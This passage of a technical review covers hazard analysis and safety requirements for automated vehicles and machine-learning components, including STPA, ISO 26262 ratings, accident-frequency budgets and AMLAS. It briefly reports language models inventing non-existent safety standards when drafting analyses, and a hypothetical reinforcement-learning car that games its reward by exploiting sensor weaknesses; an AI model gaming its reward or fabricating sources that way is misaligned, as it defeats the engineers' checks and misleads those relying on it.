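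The collision avoidance study allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Excluding duplicates, the FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those. If the STPA analyst found the same proportion of all hazards, the 22 hazards on the STPA list imply a total of about 38, eight more than the two analysts found between them. The true total would be higher if both methods tend to reveal the same easy hazards.

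The results also depend on the analysts, who decide what counts as a controller and how much detail to include. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts who make certain mistakes, such as labeling a command as feedback, should still reach the same scenario in the last step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to see. But neither the student experiment nor the collision avoidance study had two teams apply STPA to the same system, so neither can show how much results would differ between teams.

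The tables become long on a large system. Eighty features with five commands each need 1,600 entries, far fewer than the 82,160 groups of three in the previous section. But the context of a command includes what the other features are doing at the time, so the team still has to consider combinations of features when it fills in the entries. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad controllers and adding detail later. Teams can also stop exploring a cause once they have found an effective safeguard.

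### Drafting the analysis with language models

Language models could reduce this work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't omit a combination by accident. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

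Without safeguards, such tools make some dangerous mistakes, such as citing safety standards that don't apply or don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test, like "the system should be safe". Tetteh and colleagues therefore gave the model 21 written principles, including not to invent facts and to make every constraint measurable. The principles raised the average safety score on 20 adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The tool also checks the finished analysis automatically. If errors remain, an engineer must give a written reason before exporting it as a PDF or email.

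Neither the number of unsafe control actions nor the safety score measures how many real hazards the drafts miss. The poor risk ratings that Wu and colleagues found matter less here, because STPA doesn't require ratings. But someone still has to read up to 183 entries and notice what is missing.

### Systems that advise people or change themselves

When software advises a person, harm can arise even if both behave sensibly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to study such harm during early design. The human and the software are drawn as two loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Wherever information passes between the loops, the analyst asks, for example, whether small changes in the input could change the output completely.

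Larwood and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order, a busy controller may not understand it in time. The controller might then start to ignore the assistant, or follow its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues don't use STPA, and they haven't tested whether their method reveals more than other methods do.

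Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour. A car might adjust its brake controller to the conditions, for instance, and choose a setting that brakes too weakly. Diemert and Weber treat the software that makes such changes as another controller, whose commands can be unsafe in the same four ways. They sort the changes by how much engineers can establish in advance:

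| Type | What the system may change | What engineers can show beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only things that don't affect safety | That the change can't interfere with safety functions |
| I | Safety functions, using a fixed set of options | That every option is safe in all conditions |
| II | Safety functions, using a fixed set of options | Under which conditions each option is safe |
| III | Safety functions, using options not known or not proven safe in advance | Only how the system must assess an option before using it |

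Diemert and Weber applied the method to three systems from the research literature. This shows that engineers can use the method, but not that it reveals more hazards than ordinary STPA. With Type III, engineers can't examine every option during design, so the assessment the system makes while running becomes safety-critical.

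## What happens to the risk assessment when there is no driver?

Without a driver, a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) becomes stricter and much harder to complete. Controllability falls to its worst class, so many more functions need a high integrity level. The list of driving situations becomes too long to review, and exposure depends on how the car itself drives. Engineers have proposed several changes to the process, and the most developed ones set limits on how often people may get hurt.

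The car industry grades automation in levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can signal the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the driving from Level 3 upwards.

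### When nobody can take over

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, rated the same hazards at different levels of automation for the US Department of Transportation. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5. Some of these cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so the analysts chose C3, the worst controllability class. They also chose C3 for Level 3, and for Level 2 if the driver has stopped paying attention.

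| Hazard of a system that keeps the car in its lane | Attentive driver (Levels 1 and 2) | Inattentive driver at Level 2, or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It steers too little and the car leaves the lane | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| It steers too much and the car leaves the lane | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| It switches off unexpectedly | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Control passes wrongly between driver and system | ASIL B | ASIL D, if a human can take over at all |
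| It obstructs another system | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The inattentive driver gets the same rating as no driver because people are slow to resume driving. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after a period of automated driving. At 110 km/h, a car travels 24 to 46 metres in that extra time. Other studies suggest that drivers can take about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

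The unintended application of the parking brake on a motorway was rated S3, E4 and C2, which gave ASIL C. With no driver to keep the car straight and reach the hard shoulder, C2 becomes C3 and the result is ASIL D. In a car park, the same malfunction had no ASIL (S1, E4, C1), but with C3 it gets ASIL B.

The effect on a whole car depends on its functions, but the rating table gives an idea of the direction. There are 12 combinations of severity and exposure, leaving out the zero classes. This is how many of them lead to each level:

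| Result | With C1 | With C2 | With C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ASIL | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| ASIL A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ASIL B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ASIL C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ASIL D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ratings change most for hazards that almost any driver could handle. Under C0 these hazards had no ASIL, however severe the possible accident, but under C3 they can be rated ASIL D.

Choosing C3 for everything is somewhat pessimistic, because a lorry driver behind a driverless car can still brake. Koopman and Wagner, on the other hand, remarked that some people might want a class beyond C3. Such a class could separate hazards that everybody fails to avoid from those that 15 per cent of people fail to avoid, which are both rated C3 now. It could not raise the level of the worst hazards, because there is no ASIL above D. Its main effect would be to raise the levels of hazards that are less severe or arise in rarer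 situations.

The driver also lets engineers use simple safeguards. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. The driver cannot correct a violent steering movement, so the car needs an ASIL D safeguard against it, but a limit on steering force is enough. The driver can correct any gentler error, so the software that recognises the lane may need no ASIL, and one failure every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. Without a driver to correct those errors, the recognition software itself has to prevent a crash.

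### Too many situations

A HARA for a conventional function can stay short because the driver handles everything the function does not. In a companion study of lane centering from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Brewer and colleagues applied seven guide words to 24 functions and found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to one or more of five hazards. They needed only 48 driving situations to rate those hazards. For three steering and braking systems, they used between 14 and 201.

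An ADS has to handle every exception that a driver would have handled, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose a team describes each situation by the weather, the light, the road surface, the road layout, the kind of road user ahead and what that road user is doing. Five values for each condition give 5⁶ = 15,625 situations for a single hazard. At five minutes each, one engineer would need about eight months to rate them. A seventh condition with five values would raise the total to 78,125 and the time to more than three years, and the values might still not cover the police officer.

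Werling and colleagues shorten the list by including only conditions that affect how bad the consequences are. Rain, for example, makes the car more likely to fail to brake for an obstacle, but they treat the resulting collision as the same whether or not it is raining. If only three of the six conditions affect the consequences, the team has 125 situations to rate instead of 15,625.

This makes the risk assessment manageable, but the team still has to find out later how well the car performs in rain. Werling and colleagues also say they know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazardous situations, even for a car that drives itself only in traffic jams.

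### A car that chooses its own exposure

For an ordinary car, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive. An ADS sets its own speed and distance from other cars, so its design affects how often it gets into a given situation. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data from human driving may therefore not match what automated cars encounter.

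*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². This is a hazard for human drivers, who expect the brakes to work fully. An ADS with information about the fault can drive more slowly and leave longer gaps. If it is also designed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s².

Ignoring reaction time, a car needs to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop within 20 metres from 50 km/h, but at only 3.1 m/s² from 40 km/h. An ADS that passes parked cars at 40 km/h can therefore stop for a pedestrian 20 metres away even with the damaged brakes.

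This can lead to circular reasoning. A team might argue that emergencies are rare because the ADS drives cautiously, and use the low exposure to justify a low integrity level for the ADS. But the lower level would weaken the evidence that the ADS drives cautiously.

Exposure also varies by time and place. Snow is common in some areas in January and absent in July, but a HARA normally uses one rating for the whole life of the car. Warg and colleagues would rather have the ADS adjust its driving using current information about its surroundings, which makes that information safety-critical too.

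### Bad decisions by a system that works

A HARA covers only malfunctions, so it misses crashes in which nothing has broken, such as when an ADS misjudges a gap and changes lanes into another car. Engineers call the underlying shortfall in specification or performance a functional insufficiency.

Werling and colleagues use potholes to show how the assessment can miss such a hazard. If nobody has written a requirement for the car to slow down on a damaged road, driving too fast over potholes isn't a malfunction, so the HARA produces no safety requirement for it.

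They also describe a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system can do this every time. If engineers had to treat each miss as a software fault and fix it, they could never finish, because further testing would always reveal more.

Their solution is to rate dangerous behaviour without asking what caused it. An unnecessary emergency stop gets the same rating whether it results from a programming error, a hardware fault or a misread image. Warg and colleagues go further and define the function of an ADS as driving safely from A to B. Any unsafe driving is then a deviation from the specification, so one assessment can cover every cause, including both faults and poor decisions. Engineers still have to work out what driving safely means in each situation.

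### Splitting controllability in two

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, want to keep controllability and change what it measures. Their proposal, from a group that includes engineers at the automated-truck company Torc Robotics, splits it into two parts:

- **Transferability** is the car's ability to switch to a backup and reach a safe condition before a fault causes harm. It ranges from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable backup).
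- **Predictability** is how well other road users can anticipate the car's behaviour in time to respond. It ranges from P0 (good) to P3 (poor).

To combine them, engineers start with the number of the transferability class. They add nothing for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3, and cap the total at 3. A car with T1 and P2 therefore gets C2.

Engineers would measure transferability by injecting faults and recording how often the car reaches a safe condition, how long it takes and where it stops. The stopping place matters because a stopped car can block traffic. More than half a dozen robotaxis did so in a San Francisco street for a couple of hours in June 2022, according to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*.

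For predictability, engineers would check whether the car moves as people expect, makes its intentions clear, signals consistently and avoids unexplained jolts. The worst of the four results decides the class. The score for clear intentions is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of things the car might do and H is the entropy, a measure of the observer's uncertainty. The score is 0 if a pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to yield or drive on, and 0.53 if the pedestrian is 90 per cent sure that it will yield.

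If the driverless car with the faulty parking brake achieves T1 and P1, its class is C1. Using that class in the rating would lower the safety goal from ASIL D to ASIL B, below the ASIL C it had with a human driver. Shinde and colleagues say their class is only supplementary evidence and does not change the ASIL, although they also write that good classes are "associated with reduced ASIL designations". They clearly forbid counting the same backup twice, once to lower the rating and again as the safeguard the rating requires.

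The proposal would make claims about backups easier to check, but Shinde and colleagues have not calibrated the class limits or tested whether the classes predict accidents. The result also depends on which rule is chosen to combine the classes. A car with T0 and P3 gets C2 under the main rule, but C3 under an alternative that takes the worse of the two classes. Predictability is also less new than it seems, because controllability already includes the reactions of other road users, although the definition Shinde and colleagues quote mentions only the driver.

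### A budget for accidents

ASILs are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 never states what that level is. Warg and colleagues propose stating it first. Their quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening near misses to deaths. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type a share of these maximum frequencies.

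For every consequence class, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the limit. In the following example, only the split of slow collisions into 70 per cent light and 30 per cent moderate injuries comes from Warg and colleagues, who made it up for illustration. The other figures are also invented. All are per billion hours of driving:

| Incident type | Incidents | Light injuries | Moderate or severe injuries | Deaths |
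|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 20 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| All other incidents | 36 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 136 | 94 | 38 | 4 |
| Limit | – | 100 | 40 | 5 |

Each incident type becomes a safety goal, such as "keep collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at 10 to 70 km/h below 20 per billion hours". If the car could only get this rate down to 40, the totals would rise to 102, 47 and 7, exceeding all three limits. The team would then have to improve the car or reduce the rates of other incident types.

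A car maker can then turn a goal into a requirement for each encounter, as *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 100 hours and the norm allows one collision every 10 million hours, the car may hit at most one in 100,000 of these pedestrians.

The safety goals don't depend on a list of situations or on how cautiously the car drives. Warg and colleagues argue that the goals are also complete, because engineers can define the incident types so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one. The types don't cover what causes the incidents, so engineers still have to find the situations in which the car might hit someone, though they now do this while designing it. Warg and colleagues acknowledge this, and that incidents the car causes between other road users are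 harder to define.

A frequency budget fixes a weakness of integrity levels. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software components can each have ASIL A and together still count as ASIL A, even though each adds another way to violate the safety goal. With frequencies, engineers have to add up each component's contribution. But nobody has reliable failure rates for software, so Warg and colleagues would still accept evidence of careful development.

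They leave the limits open because society has not settled how safe an ADS must be. They also expect some people to object to a document that specifies how many deaths are allowed. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, proposes having the car check whether it is meeting the norm while it drives, taking into account its abilities and the current conditions.

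### Safer than which driver?

The most common way to set the limits is to require that an ADS cause less harm than human drivers, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Werling and colleagues apply this separately to each level of injury. In their illustrative figures, human drivers in motorway traffic jams cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Dividing this rate by a safety factor of 2 means the ADS would have to stay below 75.

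The result depends on which drivers engineers choose for the comparison. Koopman (2023) gives a US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019, which includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers and people not wearing seat belts. Alcohol-impaired driving was a factor in 28 per cent of fatal crashes. Excluding that share of deaths but keeping the same mileage would lower the average to about 0.79. The death rate per mile also varies by a factor of 3.4 between US states. The average car is about 12 years old, so Koopman (2024) argues that a new robotaxi should not get credit for safety features that any new car has.

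Engineers can also compare behaviour instead of accident rates. Thieme and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of a careful human driver for this purpose. But drivers differ by age, experience and country, so somebody still has to decide how a careful driver behaves.

Automation can also lower the average risk while raising the risk to some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and an automated fleet that replaced them would kill 30 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40 per cent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen therefore want limits on the risk that automation shifts onto vulnerable groups, as well as a lower average risk.

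The evidence that this has happened is weak. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents the San Francisco fire department recorded (15 per cent) were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Nobody can tell whether that is disproportionate without knowing how much the robotaxis drove there.

Warg and colleagues' norm can accommodate this objection by setting a separate limit for each group. They say it would hardly be acceptable to allot all the permitted deaths to children just because children are harder for the car to avoid.

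Koopman's other objection is that a robotaxi's good record elsewhere is no defence if it drives in a way that would be negligent for a human. A frequency limit doesn't address this objection. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman pointed out that the robotaxi company Cruise had to stop operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed, based on its data, that its cars were much safer than human drivers.

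Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies the two standards to a crash in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school. The car did well compared with an average driver, because it braked faster after detecting the child than a typical person would have. But a careful driver who saw double-parked cars, a crossing guard and other children would have slowed down before any child ran out. The average-driver standard covers only the response after the child appears, so it can miss the most important decision, which was whether to slow down beforehand.

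There seems to be a strong reason to assess both a fleet's average harm and its individual crashes. The average can show whether the fleet reduces harm overall, which no single crash can show. Examining individual crashes can reveal dangerous decisions long before there is enough data on deaths.

### What engineers do now

Recent work more often adapts the HARA than abandons it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists several adaptations, including one that adds failure mode and effects analysis. Werling and colleagues give the most detailed account from a manufacturer. Their framework, which BMW used for its first Level 3 system, combines ASILs, accident budgets and a comparison with human drivers.

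For dangerous behaviour in a short-lived situation, the team multiplies four numbers: how often the situation arises, the probability that the car behaves dangerously, the probability that this causes a collision, and the probability that the collision causes an injury. The team then has three options, which Werling and colleagues illustrate with simplified figures:

- **Accept the risk.** A tree falls just in front of the car about 6 times per billion hours, and 10 per cent of these collisions cause severe injuries. The result is 0.6 per billion hours, small enough to need no safety requirement.
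- **Change the product.** If automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that the sensors can't achieve, the company leaves the feature out.
- **Write a safety requirement.** The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane, and the automated car has to avoid hitting it.

In the third example, the situation arises once every 50 hours. If the car does not react, it always crashes, and 10 per cent of these crashes are fatal. The team allows one death per billion hours from this situation, so the probability that the car fails to react must be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in 2 million encounters.

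The ISO 26262 ratings for the same event are S3, E2 and C3, which give only ASIL B. The worst controllability class therefore doesn't always lead to the strictest level. But the engineers would not have known from ASIL B alone that they needed such a low failure probability, or that one sensor would probably not be enough.

Werling and colleagues meet the target with radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. If the sensors' misses are independent, each sensor can miss about one obstacle in 2,450 and the car will still meet the target. But if 1 per cent of those misses have a cause that affects all three sensors, the shared misses alone are about eight times what the target allows.

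ASIL decomposition can't lower the level required of the sensors, because each misses too many obstacles to meet the original requirement alone. All three stay at ASIL B, even though the design tolerates a failure in any one of them.

BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi in a city would need similar estimates for crossings, cyclists, school entrances and many other situations, and it has no driver who can take over.

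## Why is it hard to pick out the safety requirements of an autonomous system?

Koopman and Wagner gave two reasons why annotation, the step of marking the safety-relevant requirements, breaks down for driverless cars. Safety often depends on many ordinary performance requirements at once, so engineers can't single out a small group. And when a system learns from examples, its training data replace written requirements, which may leave nothing to mark.

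The objection about performance is largely right. The objection about training data goes too far, because engineers can write requirements for the data and for the trained component. But it is easy to write such requirements so that an unsafe car could meet them.

### Safety spread across ordinary requirements

Koopman and Wagner's example is an electric parking brake that can also slow a moving car. Much of its specification describes how it should do this. An illustrative version might require the brake to:

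- reach full braking within half a second of the driver pulling the switch
- slow the car at 4 m/s²
- ease off just before the car stops
- release when the driver lets go of the switch

The main danger is that the wheels lock and the car skids, which none of these lines covers. Whether the wheels lock depends on the braking force, the load and the grip of the road. On ice, a car can slow at only about 1 m/s², so braking hard enough for 4 m/s² will lock its wheels. An engineer can't mark one line as the safety-critical one, because all of them together determine whether the wheels keep turning.

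The team can partly address this by adding a separate requirement that the wheels must not lock, as in the earlier allocation example. This works for a parking brake because comparing the speed of the wheels with the speed of the car shows whether the wheels are locking.

No measurement that simple shows whether a driverless car is about to hurt someone. The danger depends on how far its cameras see, how well its software predicts movement, how fast it drives and how hard it brakes. Even a limit on sudden braking, which seems to concern only comfort, can determine whether the car stops in time. A team that marked everything relevant to safety as critical would mark most of the car. In the earlier example of a control unit with 100 software components, raising the number of critical ones from five to 60 would double the cost. Koopman and Wagner therefore wanted to write the safety requirements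 separately from those for the driving function.

### Can a training set replace a specification?

Engineers teach a neural network to recognise pedestrians by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) that people often regard the requirements as implicit in the data, and that this vagueness is attractive. But the vagueness is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers still have to show that the system controls the risk.

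*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning affects the car industry's process. The V-model relies on a full specification of each component, which a training set can't provide because it can never contain every possible input. Training doesn't count as verification either, because reproducing the training examples shows only that the network learned them.

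Salay and colleagues also discuss the deeper problem that perception may be impossible to specify completely. Psychological research suggests that rules only partly capture human categories, and that people also need examples. Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure with two moving legs would leave out a wheelchair user and perhaps someone half hidden behind a bicycle.

Engineers can still write down much of what the system must do. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but they can trace it to a hazard. They can also specify what the training and test data must cover, and write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. A height rule removes some false detections, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the network has missed.

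An integrity level such as ASIL D means less for a trained component, because part of the work it prescribes does not apply. ISO 26262 lists 34 techniques for developing individual software units, and Salay and colleagues judged that about 40 per cent of them do not apply to machine learning. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several things, which has no equivalent in a neural network. Other techniques work without changes. For example, engineers can inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

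For high integrity levels, Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data could make the error rate low enough. They recommended fault tolerance, such as using two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets. A disagreement between the two would reveal a possible error, but if both missed the same person, there would be no disagreement to detect. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) later adapted the standard's software requirements one by one for supervised learning, and ISO has since issued separate guidance on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

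### Requirements for the data and the model

Engineers can write the missing requirements using AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. It has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

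Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the steps with pedestrians at a crossing. The examples below are theirs, slightly shortened:

| What the requirement applies to | Example |
|---|---|
| The component in the car | At 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Performance of the model | Identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93; locate features to within 5 pixels |
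| Robustness of the model | Identify people in any pose and in the expected range of lighting |
| Relevance of the data | Take images from sensor positions like those on the real car |
| Completeness of the data | Include sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban street lighting |
| Accuracy of the data | Label each pedestrian's position at the point closest to the road |

They also ask for balance, meaning a suitable mix of cases. In their example, 93.6 per cent of the training data for a model that detects acute kidney failure came from men, although doctors would use the model for women too.

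An engineer could mark every line in this table as safety-relevant, so Koopman and Wagner's second objection is wrong if it means that there is nothing to mark. But meeting the data requirements does not guarantee that the network will behave safely. For example, a data set could cover every kind of lighting but include no examples of a person lying in the road.

The performance requirements can also be misleading. If people appear in 5 per cent of the images, and accuracy means the share of images classified correctly, a model that never reports a person would score 0.95 and pass. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They also point out that some errors have worse consequences than others, as reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

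Even a model's measured score depends on how people made the labels. In one study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, three retinal specialists labelled medical images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same three settled by adjudication, the model's errors fell by 30 per cent.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so it can't help a team that has overlooked a hazard. A hazard analysis also doesn't always produce goals that engineers can turn into numbers. For example, the analysis in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* leads to goals such as "ensure reliable detection and classification of objects" in varied and unfamiliar scenarios. A tester can't tell from that goal how many missed objects would be too many.

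### Why a score per image is not enough

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h and must detect a pedestrian somewhere within a 30-metre stretch to stop in time. It covers the stretch in about 2.2 seconds, so a camera that takes 10 images per second gives the network about 21 chances. The network misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of the images. The resulting risk depends almost entirely on whether the misses happen together:

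| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Chance of missing the pedestrian in all 21 images |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 10% | 10⁻²¹ |
| The network always misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and otherwise misses independently | 10.1% | 10⁻³ |
| The network always misses 1 pedestrian in 10, and never misses the others | 10% | 10% |

In the previous section's example, the target allowed the car to hit at most one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who stepped in front of it. The network in the first row easily meets that target. The one in the middle row misses it by a factor of 100, even though its score per image is almost the same.

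Successive images are rarely independent. They show the same person in the same clothes and light, from nearly the same angle, so whatever makes the network miss the person in one image will probably make it miss them in the next. A network with a better score can therefore be more dangerous. If a network misses the pedestrian in 20 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, it would almost never miss the same pedestrian in all 21, whereas a network with a 5 per cent miss rate whose misses always fall on the same pedestrians would miss one pedestrian in 20 in every image.

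A useful requirement therefore has to cover whole encounters with pedestrians, and the team has to test it separately for groups of pedestrians the network might detect less reliably. A per-image score can still be a valid requirement for the component, but only if the team can show how meeting it leads to meeting the target for encounters.

### Working down from a safety target

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a score for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are still the main safeguard, so missing a sign counts as a minor failure. The target, adapted from an earlier study, is a missed sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

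During the approach, the neural network examines 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so seven misses are enough for failure. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the limit at 10 per cent to leave a margin, which brings the chance of failure down to about 0.5 in 10,000.

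Pai also estimates that the team would need at least 26,393 independent test images to keep the measured error rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference.

This provides the missing link between a safety goal and a model's score, so an engineer can trace the 10 per cent limit back to the target. But the calculation assumes that misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that images from a moving camera are not independent. If the network always misses the 10 per cent of signs that are dirty and finds all the others, it meets the 10 per cent limit per image but fails in 10 per cent of operations, which is 500 times the target.

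Pai replies that the formula is only for setting the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic image sequences. This defence is reasonable if they also verify the target for whole approaches. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, with twelve images from one approach counting only once.

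The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. Requiring fewer detections before a warning reduces missed signs but tends to increase false alarms. The number of detections required is therefore both a safety requirement and a performance requirement, which is an example of Koopman and Wagner's first objection.

### When a reward replaces the examples

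In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for good results. Engineers have no set of labelled images whose contents they could specify, and the reward partly takes the place of a requirement. A badly chosen reward can produce strange behaviour. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to other cars and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it can't detect how close it is.

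*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. In place of data sets, the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan. The usual data requirements apply to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the real physics accurately and cover the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

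Imrie and colleagues give the example of a small simulated delivery vehicle with three safety requirements. It must have at least a 60 per cent chance of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and it must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". Read literally, this requires only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacle. They presumably meant that the chance of a collision should be at most 10 per cent.

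Because the learned software controls the whole vehicle, its safety requirements are the same as the vehicle's. This makes them easier to write than requirements for a pedestrian detector, since engineers don't have to translate the need to avoid collisions into requirements for processing images. But engineers learn less from them about where to concentrate their effort, because they all apply to the same piece of software.

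### One network from camera to steering wheel

The same thing happens in an end-to-end design, where a single network does all the driving. Salay and colleagues describe an early example in which a network calculated steering commands directly from raw sensor data, without separate software to find the lane or plan a path.

In a conventional design, a team can assign "detect pedestrians" to one component and "leave enough room to stop" to another. An end-to-end network has no such components. Researchers may find groups of connections that seem to do one job, but these groups form during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the network with slightly different data. Every safety requirement therefore applies to the whole network, which must meet the strictest integrity level among them. The team can't use ASIL decomposition inside the network to lower that level because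 it can't identify two independent parts.

For these reasons, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs. They added that such a design may in some cases need exponentially more training data than one with programmed components.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes restoring some of the missing structure by giving a large neural network a separate branch for each type of sensor, such as cameras and lidar. The branches feed a shared internal representation, which other parts of the network use to work out driving commands or the positions of objects. If the camera fails, the lidar branch should still provide enough information to continue. The paper compares the branches to the independent subsystems in ASIL decomposition.

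The comparison is weak for the design that Kirchner and colleagues describe. Their software projects the lidar data onto the camera's image and aligns the two, and then a single part of the network processes the combined data. An error in the alignment or a fault in the shared part could affect both sensors. They present a concept without test results and leave verifying the branches' independence to future work.

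### Requirements that nobody updates

Even when engineers can write good requirements for a learned system, they have to keep them up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They report that the practitioners came from 13 companies, but their list of interviewees includes only 11, among them Volvo, Scania, Zenseact and Cruise.

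Requirements debt is the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or outdated requirements that a team will have to sort out later. Saeeda and Abraham identified several ways in which it grows:

- Engineers retrain or extend a model, and the documents no longer describe what it does.
- A system that used to detect objects starts to predict their movement, but nobody writes down how accurate or how fast the predictions must be.
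- A new camera or lidar has a different range or resolution, and the change doesn't reach every document and test that depends on it.
- A company moves to an end-to-end design while its requirements still describe the old architecture.
- Software updates arrive faster than the team can verify them, which leaves a growing backlog.

A requirement can become wrong when a sensor changes, even if nobody edits it. One example in AMLAS is a requirement to locate features to within 5 pixels. With a typical camera, 5 pixels might correspond to 25 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. With half the resolution, 5 pixels would correspond to 50 centimetres, so the same requirement would allow twice the error in a pedestrian's position.

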